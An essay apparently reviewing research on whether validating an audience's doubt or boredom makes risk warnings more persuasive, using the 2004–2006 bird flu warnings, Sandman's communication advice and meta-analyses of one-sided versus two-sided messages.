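# Does Acknowledging an Audience's Doubt Make Risk Warnings More Persuasive?

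## The question, the audiences and the ways to word a warning

Risk communication is the practice of telling people about dangers to their health, safety or surroundings and helping them judge how much those dangers matter. Many of its warnings concern things that most people find remote, dull or unlikely. Advisers in the field often recommend starting such a warning with a validating opening, which treats the audience's boredom, reluctance or doubt as understandable before presenting any alarming evidence. A speaker might begin, "You have heard this before, and you have reason to be sceptical." This could plausibly make the warning more persuasive, but it could also give the audience a reason to stop listening. Which happens may depend on who is in the audience and on exactly what the speaker concedes.

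### Bird flu in 2004 and 2005

The bird flu warnings of 2004 and 2005 show the practical problem. H5N1, a strain of avian influenza, had spread through poultry in Southeast Asia and had killed 38 people by early December 2004. People seldom caught it, and hardly ever from one another. But influenza viruses mutate and swap genes, and most virologists expected that a version would sooner or later pass between people as easily as ordinary flu. In *Pandemic Influenza Risk Communication*, the American risk communication consultants Lanard and Sandman (2004) collected the experts' statements and found almost no dissent. Michael Osterholm, who directed an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, compared the situation to standing in Iowa and watching a tornado approach from 35 miles away. Lanard and Sandman thought most of the public had either never heard of the threat or had heard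 of it and were not much concerned.

Harris Interactive polled 2,236 American adults in August 2005 and found that 53% were not very or not at all familiar with avian flu, according to Infection Control Today's *Poll Reveals Many U.S. Adults are Only Moderately Concerned* (2005). For *Avian Flu Survey* (2006), Blendon, Benson and colleagues surveyed 1,043 adults by telephone in January 2006, after months of heavy news coverage. In that survey, 57% said they were concerned about the spread of bird flu in the United States, but only 15% were very concerned. The share who worried that they or a relative would catch it within a year had risen from 12% in December 2004 to 21%.

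Officials could not agree on how many deaths to warn of. The World Health Organization (WHO) had put the likely death toll of a pandemic at 2 to 7 million, but in November 2004 Shigeru Omi, its director for the Western Pacific, said it could reach 100 million. Within days the agency announced that nobody could forecast the scale (CIDRAP News, *Scale of flu pandemic not predictable, WHO says*, 2004). Osterholm complained that nobody believed the low figure. The next autumn David Nabarro, the new United Nations coordinator for influenza, spoke of 5 to 150 million deaths, and a WHO spokesman promptly went to a UN press briefing to steer reporters back to 7.4 million (Laurance, *WHO tries to play down expert warning of 150 million deaths*, 2005).

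Sandman and Lanard described the officials' dilemma in the Pan American Health Organization's *Perspectives in Health* (2005). A warning that was too soft would be lost among people's other worries, while one that was too loud could cause needless fear and economic damage, and bring accusations of crying wolf, as Omi's had. Among other things, they advised officials to acknowledge the common belief that flu is a minor illness before explaining why a pandemic would be different. They added that nobody yet knew how well their recommendations would work.

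### Low salience and four kinds of audience

Bird flu in 2005 was a low-salience risk, one that people rarely think about or rank low among their concerns, whatever its size. Salience is easy to confuse with belief. Pollsters have usually measured salience by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, objected that the answers mix how much people care about an issue with whether something is currently going wrong with it. In peacetime few people name national security, though most would still call it important. For the same reason, few will name a pandemic that has not begun. When Blendon and colleagues asked directly about the prospect of a worldwide outbreak, 62% of respondents said that it concerned them.

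People who are doing nothing about a risk can be in quite different states of mind, and a validating opening does not mean the same thing to all of them.

Some have not heard of the risk. They have no weariness or scepticism for a speaker to acknowledge, at least not about this subject.

Others have heard of the hazard and are bored. Weinstein, Sandman and Blalock (2008), in *The Precaution Adoption Process Model*, call such people unengaged. They may know a fair amount about a hazard without ever having asked themselves whether to do anything about it. In a 1986 survey of a region with high levels of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the soil, half the respondents knew what radon was but had never thought about testing their own homes. People can also become bored after too many messages on one subject, which researchers call message fatigue. In a January 2006 poll, 46%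 of Americans were not following the bird flu news closely, but the poll doesn't show how many of them had lost interest and how many never had any.

Other people doubt the warning. They may doubt that the danger is real, that it is as large as the speaker claims, that the speaker is honest, or that the recommended precaution would help. In the same poll, 27% thought that the news media were exaggerating the dangers of bird flu. They had reason to think so. In 1976 American experts feared a swine flu pandemic, and the government vaccinated about 40 million people. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine probably caused about 500 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a serious nerve disorder. H5N1 has not started a pandemic in the two decades since 2005 either. *H5N1 avian influenza case reported in China, in man entering from Vietnam* (Herriman, 2026) gives a worldwide total of 1,005 human cases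 between January 2003 and early October 2026. WHO's *Influenza A(H5N1)* (2026) still rated the risk to the general population as low after three infections among dairy workers in Washington State that autumn, one of them fatal. This record gives doubters a better argument today than they had in 2005, but it doesn't prove that the warnings then were unreasonable, since a danger with a one-in-five chance of happening does not happen four times out of five.

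The remaining group is torn. These people see reasons on both sides and have not settled.

Weinstein and colleagues sort people by asking whether they have heard of a precaution and whether they have taken it. People who haven't taken it are asked whether they have never thought about it, are undecided, have decided against it or have decided to do it. These categories concern a decision to act, so they don't measure doubt, which concerns a belief. A man who has decided not to store food may be quite sure that a pandemic is coming but think that stored food won't protect him.

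Most warnings reach all of these people at once. In *Games Risk Communicators Play*, Sandman (2005) similarly divides audiences into people who have no opinion, agree, disagree or are ambivalent. He points out that a speaker cannot send the sceptics to another room, and advises writing for whichever group matters most to the goal, even if it is not the largest.

### One warning in five versions

The following warning is a constructed example, written as if for the autumn of 2005. No agency issued it and no researcher tested it. All five versions contain this core text:

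> Bird flu could change into a disease that passes from person to person and circles the world within a year. People would have no immunity to it, and a vaccine would take months to make. The flu pandemic of 1918 killed at least 20 million people. Decide now who would look after your children if the schools closed, and get into the habit of washing your hands often.

The versions differ only in the words that come before it.

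| Version (constructed) | Words added before the core text |
|---|---|
| One-sided | None |
| Validating opening about a feeling | "Flu is a dull subject, and it is natural to be tired of warnings about it." |
| Validating opening about a doubt | "You may doubt that a pandemic will ever happen, and that is understandable." |
| Two-sided without refutation | "In 1976 experts warned of a flu pandemic, and none came." |
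| Two-sided with refutation | "In 1976 experts warned of a flu pandemic, and none came. But the virus behind that warning killed one person, and bird flu has already killed more than 60." |

The added sentences are short, and they do different things. The opening about a feeling concedes nothing about the danger, since someone can be sick of hearing about flu and still believe the whole warning. The opening about a doubt presents the sceptic as a reasonable person but gives no grounds for scepticism. The two-sided message without refutation gives the audience a real argument against the warning but says nothing kind about people who hold it. The version with refutation includes the same argument and then answers it. Readers who already had 1976 in mind learn why this case might differ, but readers who had never heard of 1976 also learn about it.

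Most studies test only one of the contrasts in this table. An experiment that compares one-sided with two-sided messages bears on the last two rows, and its results do not carry over to a sentence about being tired of flu. Everyday advice tends to combine several rows. "You have heard this before, and you have reason to be sceptical" acknowledges both weariness and doubt, and a practised speaker will usually go on to name the reason and answer it. If such a message is more persuasive than a plain warning, we cannot tell which part made the difference. Length could also affect the results, because every version except the one-sided warning is longer than the core text. A careful experimenter therefore gives the comparison group a neutral sentence of about the same length as the added text.

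### What "more persuasive" can mean

Researchers who test warnings measure at least six outcomes:

- attention: whether people read or watch to the end, and what they remember;
- trust in the source, usually ratings of honesty or expertise;
- belief that the danger is real, likely or severe;
- worry;
- intention to act or to support a policy;
- behaviour, such as getting a vaccination or ordering a test kit.

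These outcomes can move in opposite directions. A speaker who brings up 1976 may seem more honest but leave the audience less convinced that a pandemic is coming. A description of mass death may worry those who finish it and cause others to stop reading. The bird flu polls, though not experiments, also show that the outcomes are only loosely related. In the Harris poll of August 2005, most respondents were unfamiliar with avian flu, yet 62% thought it essential or very important to stockpile antiviral drugs. Five months later, 57% of Americans were concerned about bird flu, but only 2% had talked to a doctor about such drugs. A claim that an opening "works" therefore needs to specify the outcome, such as trust or vaccination.

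### How experiments measure the difference

Polls cannot show what effect a wording has, because the people who saw one message differ in other ways from the people who saw another. In a randomised message experiment, researchers assign each participant a version at random. With enough participants, the groups are alike on average in age, politics, prior doubt and everything else, so any difference in their responses beyond what chance would produce comes from the message.

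Weinstein and colleagues studied radon warnings in Columbus, Ohio, a city with high radon levels. They mailed every participant a general video about radon, then randomly assigned homeowners to receive a five-minute video about the local danger, a five-minute video on how to test a house together with an order form, a longer video that combined the two, or a letter with no further video. Nine to ten weeks later, interviewers phoned to ask whether people had decided to test and whether they had bought a kit. The final sample was 1,897 homeowners.

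The video about local danger rebutted common myths, but it also included pictures of affected houses and testimony from a neighbour, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of the rebuttals. The researchers also left out everyone who had already decided against testing, because they thought a brief message was unlikely to reverse that decision. This was sensible for their purpose, but it removed the firmest refusers from the sample.

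To compare studies that use different questionnaires, researchers convert the gap between groups to a common scale. Cohen's *d* is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around the average:

*d* = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

Suppose people rate their worry from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If one group averages 4.3 and the other 4.0, then *d* = 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.20. Other papers report the same gap as a correlation, *r*, between which message people received and how they answered. For groups of equal size, *d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²), so *r* = 0.10 is about *d* = 0.20.

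An effect of *d* = 0.20 is small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one from the better group would score higher about 56% of the time, against 50% if the message made no difference. Small effects can still matter when a message reaches millions. For a rare action, the change looks tiny in absolute terms. On the usual assumption of a bell-shaped distribution, an effect of this size would raise the share of people who take an action from 2% to a little over 3%.

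Any single experiment only estimates the effect, and a 95% confidence interval shows how precise the estimate is. The method for calculating the interval would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. A prediction interval, by contrast, is the range in which analysts expect the next similar study to fall. With 200 people in each group, an observed *d* of 0.20 has a confidence interval from roughly 0 to 0.40, which is compatible with no effect and with an effect twice the observed size. With 1,000 in each group, the interval narrows to about 0.11 to 0.29. The five warnings in the table differ only subtly, and the differences between their effects may well be smaller than 0.20. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 requires nearly 1,600 people per version, or close to 8,000 for all five.

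An average can also hide opposite reactions. Suppose a validating opening raised worry by *d* = 0.20 among people who already had doubts and lowered it by the same amount among people who had never thought to doubt. If the two groups were equally large, the average effect would be about zero. To detect this, researchers would have to ask people about their doubts before showing them the message, because the message could change their answers.

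## Why acknowledging doubt might help a warning, and why it might hurt

Peter Sandman advises speakers to begin with the audience's own belief when people disagree with them, but not to mention that belief to people who have no opinion. He argues mostly from consulting practice, not from experiments, but his reasons are a good guide to how acknowledging doubt at the start could help or hurt a warning.

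### Sandman's four games

In *Games Risk Communicators Play*, Sandman imagines a speaker who wants an audience to believe X, while some listeners may hold a rival belief, Y. For bird flu, X might be "a terrible flu pandemic could come" and Y might be "flu is a minor illness". He describes four audiences and matches each to a different "game".

With people who have no opinion, the speaker plays follow-the-leader, saying X briefly and interestingly because the main obstacle is apathy. The resulting support is weak, and a later speaker can lead the same people to Y just as easily. With people who already agree, the speaker plays echo, reminding them of what they believe, thanking them for it and suggesting something to do about it.

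Persuading people who disagree is a harder game, which Sandman named donkey. If the speaker simply repeats X or immediately rebuts Y, they answer "No, Y" aloud or in their heads, and every round gives them more practice at defending Y. So the speaker first acknowledges that many people believe Y, that there are good reasons for it, that he used to believe it himself, and that it is up to him to show otherwise. He then describes, one surprising fact at a time, how he changed his mind.

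Sandman and Lanard's bird flu advice for the Pan American Health Organization is an example of the "donkey" strategy, in which the speaker starts from what the audience already believes. They wanted officials to admit that everyone had ignored influenza for too long, and that even health authorities talk about it as if it were trivial. A senior American health official had recently explained his wife's absence from an event by saying that she had "a stomach flu", which is not influenza. Sandman and Lanard treat "flu is minor" as a belief the speaker has to address first, even though someone who shrugs off bird flu as only flu may seem to have no opinion.

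The donkey script acknowledges doubters by calling their doubt common and reasonable. It also presents the opposing argument by listing the reasons for that doubt, then answers that argument with surprising facts without announcing a rebuttal.

Sandman thinks it is a bad mistake to play donkey with people who have no opinion, because they hear all the reasons for Y first and believe it by the time the speaker reaches the facts against it. He advises against mentioning Y at all to people who have never heard of it, unless they are almost certain to hear of it soon. In that case the speaker can warn them about Y and give them reasons to reject it, though Sandman doubts that this achieves much with people who are barely listening.

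### His advice on apathetic audiences

Sandman (2003), in *Four Kinds of Risk Communication*, described apathetic people as inattentive but "undefended". They are hard to reach, but they don't want to argue. Sandman saw this as an advantage because they have few or no objections for a speaker to address.

Sandman expanded on this in The Synergist's *Watch Out!* (2007), a list of twenty recommendations for industrial hygienists, who protect workers from hazards such as fumes and noise. He recommended that their warnings be short, interesting, and on message, frighten people in proportion to the danger, and give them things to do about it. He compared motivating people to take precautions without fear to writing a novel without the letter e. He thought that with apathetic audiences, reinforcing whatever already inclines them to act usually matters more than rebutting what holds them back.

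Two items further down the list instead favor acknowledging people's lack of interest. He wrote that it is sometimes wise to remind people why they decided they were not interested, and then respectfully suggest that they reconsider. He also told speakers to "express empathy for apathy" by showing that they know the request is a burden and wish they did not have to make it. Yet a few months earlier, in *Empathy in Risk Communication* (2007), he had written that a speaker must understand people's apathy but does not have to show it.

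These pieces of advice are compatible if the speaker expresses empathy for the audience's burden rather than its boredom. Saying "I know you have plenty to worry about already" concedes that the speaker is asking for something, while "I know this subject bores you" comes close to conceding that the subject isn't worth hearing about.

Some people who look apathetic may instead be so frightened that they refuse to think about the danger, which Sandman calls denial. Alarming messages deepen their denial, and the main remedy is to validate their fear. Sandman considers denial much rarer than apathy, so this is a reason for validation only in unusual cases. Validating fear also takes different wording from validating apathy, since telling a frightened person that the subject is dull doesn't help.

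Leaving out objections can also hurt the speaker later. Sandman (1995), in *The Audiences of Risk Communication*, noted that uninvolved people can become attentive and sceptical when an issue grows prominent. Those who have heard only one side may then feel lied to, while those with a vague impression of both can tell themselves they already knew there were problems. His handout mostly concerned organisations that reassure people, but a health agency that never mentions 1976 runs the same risk. So a one-sided warning might persuade more people at first but fewer after the first critical newspaper article. In *Confirmation Bias*, Sandman therefore recommends one-sided messages only for people who are uninterested and uninformed and likely to stay so.

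### The seesaw

Sandman (1998), in *The Seesaw of Risk Communication*, claimed that people who are torn between two views tend to defend whichever one the speaker neglects. A torn listener thinks about how unlikely a pandemic is when officials insist that it would be horrific, and about how horrific it would be when they stress that it is unlikely. By this reasoning, speakers should emphasize the view they don't want the audience to take.

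Sandman's *Riding the many pandemic seesaws* (2007), written for CIDRAP, the Minnesota centre that Osterholm directed, applies this approach to pandemic warnings. People new to the subject don't yet feel the ambivalence he calls a seesaw, so the speaker first teaches them that a severe pandemic would be horrific but is unlikely in any given year. Once they feel torn, the speaker keeps repeating that it probably won't happen soon, while describing the worst case accurately and vividly. Listeners then conclude for themselves that a severe pandemic may be unlikely but could be terrible.

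On Sandman's account, the speaker's emphasis has to stay on the doubting side throughout. One opening sentence, such as "You may doubt that a pandemic will ever happen, and that is understandable," would hardly achieve this if four sentences of alarm followed it.

Sandman acknowledges that the seesaw has limits. People who firmly believe Y are glad when a speaker finally agrees with them, and they do not swing to X. Torn people who do swing remain torn, so Sandman advises the speaker to move gradually towards the middle, where both speaker and audience can admit that each side has some merit.

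When a Norwegian government communicator asked in December 2007 for studies of the principle, Sandman replied in his *2007 Guestbook* (2007), a page of readers' questions, that he could not find any in risk communication, though he had not kept up with the literature. He traced the idea to reverse psychology and to therapists who, for instance, tell a procrastinating patient to take time to procrastinate. His cases are hard to weigh as evidence. After the Tylenol poisonings of 1982, according to his CIDRAP article, Johnson & Johnson blamed itself for packaging that did too little to prevent tampering, and the brand soon recovered. He credits the self-blame, but we can't know whether the brand would have recovered as well if the company had blamed only the poisoner.

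### How a validating opening could help

Reactance is the anger and counter-arguing that arise when people feel pressed by a message. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory in 1966. For example, a woman who believes she is free to decide whether to prepare for a pandemic reads a message urging her to prepare, and feels that someone is trying to take the decision away from her. She becomes annoyed, thinks of objections, and may do the opposite to show that the choice is still hers. Of the possible threats to freedom, communication researchers are most interested in attempted persuasion, according to *When Visual Communication Backfires*. A validating opening, which grants that she may reasonably hold back, could stop this reaction early.

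The first words may matter more than later ones. In their research review *Resistance to Persuasion*, Albarracín and Karan (2022) list threats at the start of a message and forceful language among the things that make people feel their freedom is at stake. But an opening can only relieve pressure that listeners would otherwise have felt, and advice to wash your hands puts little pressure on people. In a Polish vaccine experiment, adding an admission that public opinion was divided, to reduce reactance, brought no consistent gain (*Strong correlational but no causal evidence*).

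A concession could also make the speaker seem fairer. People discount claims that serve the person who makes them. If a speaker admits something that weakens his own case, listeners may infer that he is reporting what he knows and trust the rest more. Sandman illustrated this in his *2007 Guestbook* with depleted uranium, a dense metal that armies use in munitions. Governments would owe a great deal to veterans and civilians if it proved dangerous, so people mistrust official assurances that it is safe. They would more readily believe a radical veterans' group that had examined the evidence and reached the same conclusion.

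That example is a stronger sign of honesty than any validating opening. The imagined veterans' group gives up its expected conclusion, whereas a health official who mentions 1976 still ends by telling people to prepare. The official gives up nothing by saying that it is natural to be tired of warnings, so listeners have no reason to take the remark as a sign of honesty. If apparent fairness persuades people, a two-sided message should work better than a sentence of sympathy.

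Answering an objection before the audience raises it may also help. Psychologists call this inoculation, by analogy with vaccines. People first meet a weak version of an opposing argument along with reasons to reject it, so they have a reply ready when they later meet the full argument. Albarracín and Karan cite a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of studies) in which inoculation protected people's attitudes across 54 studies. Someone who has heard why 1976 differs from bird flu should be less persuaded when a sceptical columnist brings up 1976.

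Inoculation protects an existing belief from later attack, but the bird flu warning has to both create the belief and protect it in half a minute. Inoculation also has to answer the objection it raises. A speaker who only says that doubt is understandable gives listeners no reply to use.

Audiences may also feel understood by the speaker, become less defensive and listen to what comes next. Sandman told journalists, in a discussion that Nieman Reports published, that people grow calmer when someone listens to them and then want to hear from that person. He was describing people with strong emotions who have had their say, so his point may not apply to a bored reader of a leaflet, who isn't upset and hasn't said anything.

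Advisers disagree about how to convey understanding. *Show Empathy*, an NWCPHP training page for public health workers, tells them to name the audience's emotion outright, because listeners judge a speaker's trustworthiness in the first ten to thirty seconds. Sandman finds this intrusive. In *Empathy in Risk Communication*, he reports that upset people answer "I know how you feel" with an angry "No you don't!" He recommends deflecting the feeling away from the listener, which makes the statement gentler but vaguer. About bird flu, a speaker could say, from least to most deflected, "You are bored by flu", "I used to be bored by flu", "A colleague told me she was bored by it", "Some people find flu boring" or "It can be hard to take an interest in flu".

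The limited evidence on showing understanding in conversations is mixed. On a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, replies that begin with a concession or an attempt to build rapport succeed more often (*Change My View?*, 2026), but this may be because considerate writers also argue better. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, found that conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories mainly through facts and arguments, not through rapport.

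### How it could hurt

The most obvious danger is that the opening gives readers an objection they didn't already have. A reader who had never heard of 1976 learns from the warning itself that experts have been wrong about a flu pandemic before. If she stops reading there, or remembers the objection and forgets the reply, she is more sceptical than she would have been without the opening. Mentioning doubt without giving grounds for it is less risky, but it may still make her wonder what the grounds are.

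Acknowledging doubt at the start of a warning can also make the doubt look normal. Sandman (2010), in *Empathic Communication in High-Stress Situations*, suggests validating a mistaken opinion by saying that it is common sense, that many people hold it or that the speaker once held it too. Saying that many people hold it tells listeners what others think, and Albarracín and Karan describe how people resist persuasion partly to stay in line with their own groups. A torn listener may conclude that most sensible people have dismissed the danger. Deflection, or saying "some people" instead of "you", adds to this problem because it also tells the listener that others have doubts. Saying "I used to think so too" avoids the problem, provided it is true.

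Acknowledging doubt also takes time, which matters when the audience's attention is short. The Synergist article describes reaching apathetic people with an eight-second sound bite or a fifteen-second public service announcement. "Flu is a dull subject, and it is natural to be tired of warnings about it" has sixteen words and takes about six seconds to say. It would fill most of the sound bite before the speaker had mentioned any danger. In a half-hour talk to an audience that cannot leave, the same sentence would use very little of the available time.

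The opening may also remind people that they are bored. Sandman warns that people deny feelings such as fear and anger when someone names them too directly, but people are rarely ashamed of being bored, so they will probably just agree that the subject is dull. An expert who calls the subject dull also gives listeners a good reason to stop paying attention.

The opening may backfire with doubters by bringing their doubt to mind. In Albarracín and Karan's account, people begin to resist a message by recalling the attitude they already have, and attitudes that come to mind easily last longer. Sandman objects to opening with a rebuttal because it makes people rehearse Y. But praising Y also brings it to mind, and may give people better reasons for it than they had thought of themselves. The donkey game depends on people defending a belief less fiercely when the speaker has just praised it. That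 is plausible, but Sandman cites no test of it.

Opening with an acknowledgment of doubt may also forewarn doubters that someone is about to try to persuade them. "You may doubt that a pandemic will ever happen," for example, is a fairly clear signal. Forewarning irritates people and makes them look for counter-arguments, according to Albarracín and Karan.

### Predictions for each audience

The arguments so far suggest that acknowledging doubt affects different people differently. This table compares those effects with the effect of a plain warning. People who are tired of repeated warnings have their own row because their boredom has a different cause.

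| Audience | What could help | What could hurt | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has not heard of the risk | Almost nothing | A new objection; lost seconds | Worse |
| Has heard of it but never thought about it | Sympathy for the burden | Lost seconds; a reminder of boredom | Slightly worse, unless the boredom rests on a belief such as "flu is minor" |
| Tired of repeated warnings | Less reactance; feeling understood | A reminder of the tiredness | No change or a small gain |
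| Doubts the warning | Less reactance; a fairer source; an answer to the objection | Rehearsing the doubt; forewarning | Better if a good answer follows, uncertain otherwise |
| Torn | A fairer source; the seesaw | Doubt looks normal | Better if the speaker keeps conceding what is uncertain |

These effects are inferred from theories and practical advice, and their sizes are unknown. In a mixed audience, even a small loss among the majority can cancel a larger gain among doubters. In January 2006, 27% of Americans thought the media were exaggerating bird flu. If an opening made a warning more persuasive to them by *d* = 0.20, a loss of about 0.07 among everyone else would cancel the gain. For low-salience risks, many people are by definition in the first two rows, so an opening that helps doubters could still lower the average.

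Sandman's scheme is also hard to prove wrong after the fact. If a validating opening fails, a defender of the scheme can always say the speaker misjudged the audience and played donkey with people who needed follow-the-leader. To test the scheme fairly, researchers have to state in advance which audiences the opening should help.

### Is it manipulative?

In *Games Risk Communicators Play*, Sandman himself raises the objection that the speaker allies with an opinion he is plotting to change. He tells anyone who finds this manipulative not to do it, but says he finds it respectful, because the speaker attends to what the audience believes and offers reasons that might work for them, not the reasons that convinced him. He adds that someone who thinks other people are wrong can only ignore, coerce or persuade them, and he considers persuasion the most respectful of the three.

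This is a good reply to the charge that the method is disrespectful, but a weaker one to the charge that it is deceptive. Choosing reasons that suit the audience is harmless if the reasons are true. But the audience may take the opening for sincere agreement, and would then feel tricked on learning why the speaker said it.

Sandman says that empathy is not a strategy and that speakers should not fake it or agree with falsehoods, though they may acknowledge how things look to the audience. *Empathy in Risk Communication* gives an example. After the tsunami of December 2004, people in Southeast Asia avoided fish because they feared that the fish had fed on the dead. Lee Jong-wook, then head of WHO, told a reporter that he was eating fish every day, "No problem." Sandman and Lanard wished that he had admitted to hesitating before he ate it. But Sandman added that if Lee had felt no hesitation,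 he should not have claimed any. Lee could instead have talked about a colleague who hesitated, or expressed sympathy for people who felt uneasy.

Under Sandman's own rule, an epidemiologist in 2005 who had always thought that people who shrugged off bird flu were simply wrong could not use most of the donkey script. She could not say that she used to believe bird flu was minor, or that there were good reasons to believe it. She could truthfully say that many people believed it, but that would make the belief look normal.

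The most common way to acknowledge doubt, "that is understandable", is difficult because it can mean either that the speaker sees how people came to their opinion or that the opinion is sensible. The speaker means the first but can expect many listeners to hear the second. If the phrase calms people only because they misunderstand it, it is deceptive, even though each word is defensible.

She may still honestly agree with parts of the doubt. The pandemic that experts feared in 1976 did not come, ordinary flu is mild for most people, and a severe pandemic in any particular year is unlikely. Sandman urges speakers facing outraged people to acknowledge whatever those people are right about, even if it is a tenth of one percent of the truth. Following this rule would keep her from saying anything false, but she could still dwell on that fraction until it seems to be half the truth, so she also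 has to make clear how much weight she gives it.

The seesaw raises a harder question about the speaker's honesty. Sandman considers it dishonest to take a position one believes is completely wrong, but he defends stressing the less convenient side when both sides contain some truth. The CIDRAP article goes further, advising a speaker who thinks that failing to prepare would be irresponsible to come closer to "admitting" that opinion than to "proclaiming" it. Every fact she gives may be true, while her tone suggests that she is less worried than she is. In the *2007 Guestbook*, Sandman distinguishes tricking people onto the seesaw's empty seat from helping them live with two truths at once, and calls the second far more respectful.

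She could in good conscience say something like, "Experts warned of a flu pandemic in 1976 and none came, so I can see why people doubt this warning. I think they are mistaken, and here is why." This explains the doubt without endorsing it, and listeners would have no reason to feel tricked when they learned her purpose. But it states her disagreement in the second sentence, which the donkey game tries to delay, so she may lose some of the calm that a warmer opening would have created.

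## What the experiments on two-sided messages add up to

When an epidemiologist brings up 1976, admits that it gives people a reason to doubt, and then explains why bird flu is different, she is giving a two-sided message with refutation. Persuasion researchers have compared such messages with one-sided ones since the Second World War, so we know far more about this kind of warning than about one that opens with a sentence of sympathy.

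The idea of matching a message to the audience's opinion dates from the earliest research. Carl Hovland and his colleagues played American soldiers radio talks arguing that the war against Japan would be long. They reported in 1949 that a talk with only supporting arguments worked better on men who already agreed, while a talk that also mentioned opposing arguments worked better on men who did not. Sandman's advice to echo people who agree and to start from the beliefs of people who disagree follows the same pattern. Later researchers found that whether the speaker answered the opposing argument mattered more.

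### Answered and unanswered objections

In 1987 Jackson and Allen pooled the early experiments and found that two-sided messages with refutation were the most persuasive, followed by one-sided messages and then two-sided messages without refutation. Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990) tested this ranking with 17 different messages in *Testing a model of message sidedness*. They used several because, with a single pair of texts, an experimenter cannot tell whether the format made the difference or one text just had a weaker argument. The ranking held consistently across the messages, and Allen's 1991 meta-analysis agreed with it.

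Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher, published a larger meta-analysis in 1999, covering 107 experiments and 20,111 people. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) gives his averages for the two kinds of two-sided message. In 42 experiments, messages that refuted the opposing argument were more persuasive than one-sided messages, by an average of *r* = 0.08. In the other 65, messages that mentioned an opposing argument without answering it were less persuasive than one-sided messages, by an average of *r* = 0.05.

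These averages correspond to *d* = 0.16 and *d* = −0.10. On a 1-to-7 worry scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, answering an objection would add about 0.24 points and leaving it unanswered would subtract about 0.15.

Mentioning the other side helps a little when the message answers it and hurts a little when it doesn't. The two effects almost exactly cancel when combined. Weighting each average by its number of experiments gives (42 × 0.08 − 65 × 0.05) / 107, or about 0.001. Someone who looked only at this combined average would conclude that mentioning the other side makes no difference.

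A single experiment can easily miss an effect this small. The experiments in O'Keefe's collection averaged 188 participants, and an experiment of that size has only about a one-in-five chance of detecting *d* = 0.16. This may be why researchers contradicted one another for so long. Cornelis (2013) noted in *Persuasive Effects of Two-Sided Social Marketing Messages* that some had found that a two-sided message needs refutation, while others had found that refutation made no difference.

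Cornelis also measured attention, which matters a great deal when a risk is dull. In an experiment on discouraging excessive sunbathing, two-sided messages drew more attention than one-sided ones, and people remembered more of what they said. A concession may therefore not waste the audience's few seconds of interest, although people in an experiment have agreed to look at the message and a passer-by has not. The two-sided messages about sunbathing worked better with arguments about looks than with arguments about health. In a second experiment, on exercise, people responded better to arguments about whichever they cared about more, their health or their appearance. A speaker may therefore gain little by answering an objection that her audience doesn't care about.

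### Credibility, advertising and what the audience already thinks

O'Keefe found that, outside advertising, audiences judged two-sided messages that refuted the objections they raised to be more credible than one-sided messages, and were more persuaded by them. In advertising, a message that admitted a flaw without refuting it seemed more credible than one that admitted nothing, but was about as persuasive.

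The usual explanation is that admitting a flaw makes the advertiser's praise look less self-serving. In advertising, this gain in trust apparently offsets the harm the admission does. The 65 experiments without refutation include advertisements, so the loss outside advertising was probably somewhat larger than the average of 0.05.

Two-sided advertisements also typically praise a product's more important features and admit a weakness in a less important one. A bird flu warning could do something similar by admitting that arranging emergency childcare is tedious, which gives readers no reason to doubt the danger. But admitting that experts wrongly expected a pandemic in 1976 does give them a reason to doubt it. The success of two-sided advertising is therefore little reason to leave such an admission unanswered.

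O'Keefe also checked whether the results depended on the audience's initial position, and found that it hardly mattered. This counts against Hovland's conclusion and against the advice to save the opposing argument for sceptics. O'Keefe's evidence suggests that a speaker who answers the objection should persuade both supporters and opponents slightly better than a one-sided speaker would, so she does not need to know the audience's position beforehand.

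The experiments do not settle how to address people who have no opinion. The classic ones compare people who favour a position with people who oppose it, and a person who has never thought about bird flu does neither. Sandman warns most firmly against presenting the opposing case to people who have no view. An experimenter could test this warning by recruiting people who have never heard the objection, showing them the objection with its answer, and asking them about the danger some weeks later, when they may have forgotten the answer.

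### Forecasting the next campaign

An average over many experiments does not show how much the effect varies from one message to another. A choice with an effect of *r* = 0.08 every time would be more useful to a health agency than one with an effect of 0.40 half the time and −0.24 the other half, though both average 0.08. The prediction interval, which gives the likely range for the effect in the next similar study, reflects that variation. With enough studies, the confidence interval around the average can become very narrow while the prediction interval stays wide.

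In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) calculated both intervals for 30 choices that writers of persuasive messages face, such as whether to use humour or tell a story. The underlying meta-analyses covered 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. The median average effect was about *r* = 0.10, and 28 of the 30 prediction intervals included both positive and negative values. So for nearly every choice, the option that works better on average can be expected to do worse in some campaigns.

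For sidedness, O'Keefe and Hoeken used O'Keefe's 107 experiments. The average effect was *r* = −0.002, with a confidence interval from −0.035 to 0.030 and a prediction interval from −0.277 to 0.273. Mentioning an opposing argument therefore has an average effect very close to zero, but its effect in an agency's next leaflet could be fairly large in either direction. The prediction interval runs from about *d* = −0.58 to 0.57, so the leaflet could plausibly score as much as 0.85 points below or above a one-sided version on the worry scale.

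The agency can improve its odds by answering the objection, and a rough calculation shows by how much. The width of the prediction interval implies that effects vary between studies with a standard deviation of about 0.14. Whether a message answers the objection accounts for about a fifth of the variance, which leaves a standard deviation of about 0.12 within each kind of message. The forecasts below assume that effects follow a bell curve with the same spread for both kinds.

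| Two-sided message, compared with a one-sided one | Experiments | Average *r* | Average *d* | Range for the next campaign (*r*) | Chance of beating the one-sided version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With refutation | 42 | 0.08 | 0.16 | −0.17 to 0.33 | about 3 in 4 |
| Without refutation | 65 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.30 to 0.20 | about 1 in 3 |
| Both kinds together | 107 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.28 to 0.27 | about 1 in 2 |

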